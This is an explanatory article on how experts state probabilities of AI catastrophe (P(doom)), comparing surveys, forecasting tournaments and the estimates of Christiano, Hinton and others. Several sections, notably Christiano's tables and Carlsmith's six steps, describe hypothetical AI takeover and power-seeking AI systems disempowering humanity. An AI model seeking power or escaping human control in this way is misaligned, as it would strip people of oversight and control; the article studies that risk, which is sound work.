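# How confident experts are that AI could cause catastrophe, and how they say so

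## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think that it could cause a catastrophe as grave as human extinction, and some of them give a percentage for the possibility, informally called P(doom). Among experts who take the danger seriously, the figures range from about one percent to more than 99 percent. They vary partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use the term P(doom) for different events, dates and assumptions.

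A stated probability of AI catastrophe most often refers to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work.

### Credence and frequency

A P(doom) figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers have long linked credences to bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out a version in which a person has a credence of 0.3 in an event if 0.3 units is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This definition is hard to apply to the end of the world because the winner would probably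 be unable to collect, as with a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid most of this difficulty by asking what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

Probability can also mean frequency. An insurer can count how many houses of a certain type burned down last year and divide by the number of such houses. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count. If probability were only frequency, a coin that someone tossed once and then melted down would have had a probability of heads of exactly 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. On his view, P(doom) has no meaning either. Isaac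 King (2024), who urges people to drop the term in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, reports that some opponents of the worried camp say much the same online. The usual reply is that people often attach probabilities to unrepeatable events, such as a presidential election, and seem to mean something by them.

An estimate based on how often similar cases ended in catastrophe depends on which cases count as similar, so it does not settle the question. Past technologies have never ended humanity, which suggests a probability near zero, but encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one suggest a much higher probability.

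A person's credences must be coherent, meaning that they must obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 10 percent to human extinction by 2100 and 5 percent to existential catastrophe by 2100 has made a mistake, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Orthodox Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, add only a rule for revising credences in light of new evidence. Two people can follow both rules and still hold credences of 2 percent and 90 percent for the same event.

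### How the term spread

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members like to state their beliefs as explicit probabilities. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that scaring people was good marketing. The term stayed within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public, and journalists started asking executives and researchers for their estimates.

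Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic voices in the field, dislikes the term "p(doom)". The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaint that the number works socially like an astrological sign, and that people who quote the same figure may expect very different things to happen.

### Four things an estimate must fix

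Forecasting tournaments show how much detail a checkable question needs. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites a question from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, about whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013. A P(doom) figure alone is far vaguer. To make it usable, a speaker has to specify the event, the deadline, the condition and the protective action that the estimate assumes.

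A stated probability of AI catastrophe can refer to different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Forecasting studies often count an event as a global catastrophe only if more than 10 percent of people alive die within a set period. An AI takeover means that AI systems that do not share human values hold decisive power over the world, whether or not people survive. A takeover that leaves most people alive is still an existential catastrophe. An engineered pandemic that kills a billion people is a global catastrophe, but humanity might recover from it.

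A reader of King's essay invented a conversation to show how people can misunderstand each other's P(doom). Alice and Bob both think disempowerment very likely, and neither worries much that AI will kill everyone. Alice quotes a P(doom) of 90 percent, meaning disempowerment. Bob quotes 5 percent, meaning extinction, and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment unlikely, but he puts it at 95 percent and finds it acceptable, so they never discuss their actual disagreement. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger says that to address this problem, his team asked about extinction and lesser catastrophes in separate questions, each with several dates.

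What a stated probability means depends partly on the period it covers. King lists versions of p(doom) that cover five to ten years and others that cover 80 to 200, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time at all. A steady risk of one percent a year, for example, would come to about 10 percent over ten years and about 53 percent over 75.

**The condition.** A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens, for example that someone builds superintelligence. An unconditional one makes no such assumption. The two are connected by a sum, in which S stands for superintelligence arriving by the deadline:

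P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe, given S) + P(not S) × P(catastrophe, given not S)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive by the deadline, and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Her probability of catastrophe from superintelligence by the deadline is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and weaker AI might add a little to the total. If a colleague agrees with her on every point, she can still tell a journalist 40 percent, the conditional probability, while he says about 20 percent, the overall one. The journalist will then report a twofold disagreement.

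People can also state the same probability of catastrophe while holding different views. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence is 80 percent likely and catastrophe 25 percent likely if it comes, while another thinks superintelligence is 25 percent likely and catastrophe 80 percent likely if it comes. Both will quote 20 percent. If they learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive, the first would move to 25 percent and the second to 80. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed that people always state separately how likely artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across the board) is and how likely catastrophe is if it arrives.

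**Protective action.** Yudkowsky's first objection to p(doom) is that a useful figure has to depend on what people do. Suppose the researcher's 40 percent breaks down further. If superintelligence arrives, she thinks there is an even chance that governments and companies will have taken strong protective measures. She puts catastrophe at 10 percent with the measures and 70 percent without them, which averages to 40. She now has four honest answers to one question:

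| What she assumes | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives, without strong protective measures | 70% |
| Superintelligence arrives, with or without the measures | 40% |
| Nothing (superintelligence route only) | 20% |
| Superintelligence arrives, with strong protective measures | 10% |

The LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's complaint recommends that people at least separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the overall risk. One reader objected that whoever builds superintelligence will use the techniques available by then, so the "present techniques" figure may be far too high as a forecast, and that listeners will mistake it for one. Both points seem right, so the split helps only if people state the condition whenever they give the number.

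Even an estimate with all four parts in place can reflect either the speaker's own impression alone or an adjustment for the views of people who disagree. Hinton has given both kinds, putting the probability at more than 50 percent on his own impression and at 10 to 20 percent after taking others' views into account. A contributor to *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong discussion, notes that "the probability that we're doomed" can also suggest the chance that catastrophe is already inevitable, which is lower than the chance that it will happen.

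### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many claims a 10 percent probability, about one in ten comes true.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that complete confidence scores 1 when wrong and 0 when right, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

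Suppose it rains on four days out of five. A forecaster who says 80 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, and her average squared error is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5, or 0.16. Her rival says 90 percent on each wet day and 30 percent on the dry one. He is less well calibrated, since it rained every time he said 90 percent, but his average squared error is lower, at (4 × 0.01 + 0.09) / 5, or about 0.03, because he gave the actual outcome a higher probability than she did on all five days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mention this kind of case as a reason why some philosophers think calibration is a poor measure on its own.

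Neither measure works directly on an existential catastrophe. If one expert gives a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, another gives 90 percent, and none occurs, their scores are 0.0025 and 0.81. The safe outcome favours the first expert, who gave it a probability of 95 percent, compared with the second's 10 percent. But it cannot show that the second was badly calibrated, because forecasts at 90 percent should fail one time in ten and this is only one forecast. If humanity dies out instead, the first expert scores about 0.90 and the second 0.01, but nobody is left to calculate the scores. Any record of extinction forecasts that people can read will therefore contain only outcomes that count against high estimates.

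If people survived an AI takeover, they could score earlier forecasts of it, but too late for the scores to be useful. Forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Researchers can still score the same forecasters on nearer-term questions, but how far skill at those carries over is disputed.

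### Three meanings of "confidence"

People in this debate use "confident" in different senses. They may mean that an expert assigns a high probability to an outcome. In this sense, an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95 percent is confident that it will happen, and one who puts it at 0.1 percent is even more confident that it will not.

They may instead mean that new evidence would hardly change the number. Suppose two people each give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads. One has seen it tossed a thousand times, with 500 heads, and the other has never seen it tossed. Both then see it land heads ten times in a row. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for learning from repeated trials, the chance of another head is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). The first person's estimate rises to 50.5 percent and the second's to about 92 percent. The AI researcher Neel Nanda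 had this sort of confidence in mind when he refused to give an interviewer his P(doom), explaining that he was "not particularly confident" in his answer. Stubbornness can also keep a number stable, so a stable number is not always well founded.

Confidence may also mean an assured manner of speaking. If an expert states a 10 percent risk without hedging, her audience may well think she expects the worst, while another expert can think catastrophe is 90 percent likely and say so hesitantly.

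How stable an estimate should be depends partly on the kind of uncertainty behind it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, as with a coin still in the air. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with a coin that has already landed under someone's hand, an example from Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*. Uncertainty about AI catastrophe seems mostly epistemic, because much of it concerns how hard superintelligence is to control, which research could in principle reveal.

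### Who counts as an expert

The philosopher Haim Gaifman described an expert probability as one that a person would adopt as her own just from learning it. Most people treat a local weather forecaster's chance of rain this way. Nobody has earned that kind of trust on AI catastrophe, but four groups can each claim some relevant knowledge.

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work and what current methods can do, but they have not necessarily studied catastrophic risk. The LessWrong post on Yudkowsky complains that many mainstream AI experts pay little attention to the arguments about it. Safety researchers know those arguments best, along with the evidence on how AI systems misbehave and how well the remedies work. They are also self-selected, since people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to enter the field. Company leaders see unreleased models and spending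 plans before outsiders do, and they help decide how much protective action anyone takes. However, they have a commercial interest in how dangerous and powerful their products seem.

Forecasters offer skill with probabilities rather than technical knowledge. The best known are superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters' pooled forecasts. Typical tournament questions ask whether a country will enter a recession within a year or who will win the next election, so this record is stronger evidence of good judgment over short periods than over the rest of the century.

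In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters and experts in the same tournament. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The participants spent four months sharing their best arguments, and had incentives to do so. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's mind.

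## How far apart are the experts' estimates?

Individual experts have put the probability of AI catastrophe as high as 99.99 percent, while some sceptics decline to give a number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer, collects several of the best-known figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes other experts. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes a statement by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that drew wide public attention in September 2026.

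| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | None given | Not given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | More than 50% | The existential threat from AI | None given | 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, allowing for others' views | 10–20% | "p(doom)" | None given | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | Not given |
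| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | About 20% | "p(doom)" | None given | Not given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number | "p(doom)" | None given | Not given |

Only Hubinger's estimate specifies both an event and a deadline. He said of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The figures for Yampolskiy, Musk and Amodei are second-hand, and we can't tell from them whether Musk and Amodei agree, since a "catastrophic outcome" might leave most people alive. LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess and says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which can't be turned into a number without an estimate for nuclear war. Hinton puts little more weight on his own figures. He told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are giving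 a "gut feeling", and Harford reports that in a BBC interview Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Full quotations help, but they also show that experts frame the question differently. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback, gave a 20 percent probability that most humans would die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46 percent probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. His ten years start when that AI exists, whereas Hubinger's started in 2026, so their estimates cannot be ranked. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind also said about 20 percent in 2023, but her interviewer had asked for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. Dan Hendrycks, who directs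 the Center for AI Safety, said that year that his figure was more than 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier.

According to the book's website, everyone it quotes at length signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its figures therefore show how widely estimates vary among worried experts, but they are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

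### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) instead surveyed a defined population, people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. The researchers emailed about 20,000 of them in October 2023, offering $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

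Each participant received one of three questions at random about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For a separate question, all participants had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

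| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

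Extinction caused by humans losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the question that specified loss of control produced a higher mean and twice the median. Different people answered the two questions, so the researchers were inconsistent as a group, but not necessarily as individuals. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making a catastrophe easier to imagine.

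Depending on how the question was worded, between 41 and 51 percent of participants put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

Reports often shorten these results to "the risk of extinction", but the questions also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that nobody knows how the probability divides between literal extinction and disempowerment. Some participants commented that they had other bad outcomes in mind.

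The answers were almost the same in 2022, when the general question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 15.7 percent among 149 respondents. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Most of the risk questions set no deadline, so an earlier arrival would not necessarily raise the estimates, though one might expect them to rise because there would be less time to prepare. Grace ran the survey again in 2024. The FAQ, which she wrote after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, still described the 2024 results as coming soon.

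### Experts against superforecasters

The survey took people about a quarter of an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took far more work. Participants worked in teams, answered dozens of forecasting questions and wrote out their reasons. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

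The institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the results for all causes together. The median expert put a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI:

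| Group | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

A confidence interval here describes how much the group's median might have changed with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure any forecaster was or how much the forecasters disagreed.

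The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was much larger for nearer dates. For 2050, the medians were 1.1 percent for the AI experts and 0.03 percent for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 37. For 2030, they were 0.02 percent and 0.0001 percent, a ratio of 200. In percentage points, however, the gap was wider for later dates.

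Hadshar probably swapped the counts in reporting 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The journal article reports answers on AI extinction from 74 experts of all kinds and 88 superforecasters, so more than 80 superforecasters must have taken part.

### The expert panel of 2026

Both exercises are now old. The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researcher survey closed in October 2023. The most recent large set of estimates comes from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys in waves. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes 339 experts alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three waves.

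Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the institute summarised it in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked for the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI, counting deaths over five years. With about eight billion people alive, the 10 percent threshold comes to more than 800 million deaths. Participants answered for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

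| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to count. Some expected smaller disasters to force protective measures first.

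Under rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI. The institute also divided each participant's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of any catastrophe. For the median expert, AI accounted for 67 percent of the total risk under rapid progress and about 30 percent under slow progress. The experts seem to disagree partly about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so they might count a war or pandemic in which AI played some part. Others treated those dangers as largely separate from AI.

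These are conditional probabilities, so a reader who wants one overall figure has to weight the scenarios. The panel has published what look like weights. In its first waves, the average expert gave 23 percent to rapid progress by 2030 and 28 percent to slow progress, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. If the risk in that middle case lies between the slow and rapid figures, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4 percent (0.23 × 10 + 0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 2) and about 8 percent (0.23 × 10 + 0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 10).

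Those weights are less reliable than they look. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) stresses that they depend heavily on how the question was worded. The survey asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each scenario. An expert who felt sure that 23 percent of her colleagues would choose "rapid", and that most would choose something else, could answer 23 percent while thinking it almost impossible that the panel as a whole would judge progress rapid. After this criticism, the institute changed its report to describe the figure as a prediction about panellists, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Medians from different questions also cannot be combined the way one person's credences can. The range of 4 to 8 percent is therefore only a rough guide.

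Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The usual order of the groups reversed, with the median superforecaster giving it 70 percent, the median expert 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Superforecasters are evidently not sceptical of every claim that AI will do harm. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The institute's summary does not give the superforecasters' median for the global catastrophe or the spread of the experts' answers.

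Other studies with a lower bar for catastrophe have also produced higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, who considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030. MIT's page on the study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. This definition helps explain why the estimates are so far above the panel's 0.08 to 1 percent for the same year. *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of national security professionals, set the bar at ten million deaths, and 40 percent of respondents gave AI at least a 5 percent chance of causing that.

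Some forecasts of AI catastrophe now come from AI systems. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to superforecasting. Harford reports that its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Both figures are below what the median expert in Wave 9 gave under rapid progress. The project's figure for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5 percent. It also forecasts losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which happen often enough for people to check the forecasts.

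### What a median hides

The median is the middle estimate in a group, so it does not show how far apart the other estimates are. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero, and some answered exactly zero. At least a tenth of them gave less than 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near-certainty. The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians is small compared with the disagreement within each group.

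When answers are this spread out, the combined estimate depends heavily on how they are combined. Suppose three experts give 1, 5 and 50 percent. The mean is 18.7 percent and the median is 5 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the three experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.081, which converts back to a probability of 0.081 / 1.081, or about 7.5 percent.

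The same three opinions can thus support a headline figure of 5, 7.5 or 18.7 percent. The methods also differ in how they respond to extreme answers. If the most worried expert moves from 50 to 99 percent, the mean rises to 35 percent and the geometric mean of odds to about 27 percent. If the least worried expert moves from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the mean barely changes, at 18.3 percent, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.7 percent. The median stays at 5 percent in both cases. A single answer of zero would bring the geometric mean of odds to zero, however worried the other experts were.

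The 2023 survey had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent on the same question because a minority of researchers gave high probabilities, which pulled the mean up. Neither figure is the true opinion of the field. The mean is better for someone who thinks one of the researchers is right but has no idea which. The median is better for someone who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks, without a few extreme answers affecting the result.

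Another weakness of very low answers is that they depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. When the institute asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could lower an expert's figure a thousandfold.

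Grace answers in the FAQ that this is unlikely to explain her survey's results. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would probably enter 0 or 1 percent rather than 5. She also points out that many participants gave 10 percent or more, which is too high to be a rounded version of a tiny number. Her argument works better for the survey's median than for the tournament's estimates for 2030, where the medians themselves were tiny fractions of a percent.

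### Who answers

People who attend events about AI catastrophe tend to think it likely. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk Soares gave at Harvard about his book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the general extinction question from the 2023 survey and matched the answers of 89 people who replied both before and after the talk. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band before the talk, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers, and in the 60 to 80 percent band afterwards. The adapted question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may explain some of the difference between attendees and researchers, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

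Specialists in AI safety are self-selected too. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* warns readers to allow for self-selection when interpreting such results. The figures are useful for learning what such leaders think, but not what AI experts in general think.

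The tournament's experts fall between those leaders and AI researchers at large. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a leading concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Experts were also far more likely to drop out: 51 percent did, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement suspects that the experts who signed up for months of debate about existential risk were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so gave higher estimates. Nobody seems to have tested this, but some of the gap between experts and superforecasters could reflect which experts chose to take part rather than what they know.

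The 2023 researcher survey is less exposed to self-selection, although only 15 percent of the people it reached replied. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also checked who replied. Women were about a third less likely to respond than the average invitee and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and those who did respond gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result slightly.

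Grace's most telling check was the median among researchers who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5 percent. These researchers can hardly have joined the survey to spread alarm about extinction, so it is unlikely that worried volunteers alone produced the figure. Researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, found a clearer pattern, in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. If the researchers who ignored Grace's invitation were less familiar with the subject than those who accepted it, the true median for the field could be somewhat below 5 percent.

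## How does one expert's estimate divide among specific scenarios?

One person's P(doom) usually covers several disasters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls "doom" a "catch-all for several paths to catastrophe", from people using AI to build weapons to AI systems escaping human control. Someone who gives a single number may think one of these paths is likely and another is remote.

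Christiano's 2023 estimates come from a longer list, which he published because people kept confusing his answers to different questions.

### Christiano's overlapping totals

Christiano gave three overall estimates and divided each into parts. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that can make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

| Event | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over. 7%: those systems do not, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later |
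| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of an AI takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: AI takeover. 9%: mass death without a takeover. 15%: some other way |

The "other ways" in the last row include a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and humanity driving itself crazy during a period of very fast change.

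Adding the three totals would give 88 percent, which is wrong because they overlap. The 11 percent for deaths in a takeover is part of both the first total and the second, and the third total contains the other two. Without the overlaps, his list comes to this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| Takeover, but most humans survive the first ten years | 11% |
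| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but an irreversibly damaged future | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano thought takeover and mass death were about equally likely, but that either could happen without the other. By his estimates, most people survive the first decade in half of the scenarios where AI takes over, and nearly half of the scenarios with mass death involve no takeover.

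People who survive a takeover may still die of it later. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model extinction both immediately after a takeover and later, for instance when the AI acquires a new capability. Christiano counted only the first ten years, so his probability that a takeover eventually kills most people must be at least 11 percent. One reader pointed out that the 54 percent at the bottom has to include futures that are terrible for a very long time but not forever, such as a thousand-year dictatorship that AI keeps in power.

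Christiano's estimates are less precise than they look in the tables. He did not put a ten-year limit on the takeover figure, but he told a reader who asked about this that nearly all of the takeover risk fell within those ten years. He also treated "most humans die" and "extinction" as nearly interchangeable in the 9 percent figure, and admitted that this was imprecise. Only the 15 percent for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his own research, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

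All the figures assume that people will try to prevent the worst outcomes. Christiano said he would put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50 percent instead of 15 if nobody made any effort to prevent it, though he found "no effort" hard to define.

Christiano gave a later view when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...". Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. He added that if humanity did lose control, "most people could die". He attached no probability to either claim, but "expect" suggests that he thinks loss of control is more likely than not without better alignment, while "could" makes the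 claim about deaths much weaker.

A footnote gives Christiano's unconditional estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which is 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. These figures are compatible with the conditional claim, because superintelligence might not arrive within three years and alignment might improve before it does. They also imply that he expects the annual risk to rise, since it would have to average about 6 percent in the second and third years.

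The 15 percent equals his 2023 figure for takeover by human-built AI, but the older figure was not tied to a date. If he means roughly the same event, he now expects as much risk in three years as he previously expected over the whole period before human thinking becomes obsolete.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Christiano added together the probabilities of separate disasters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead divided one kind of disaster into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

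| Step | What has to happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is very capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
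| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability for step 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. For step 2, he expected planning and an understanding of power to be useful in many jobs, but gave a 20 percent chance that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead.

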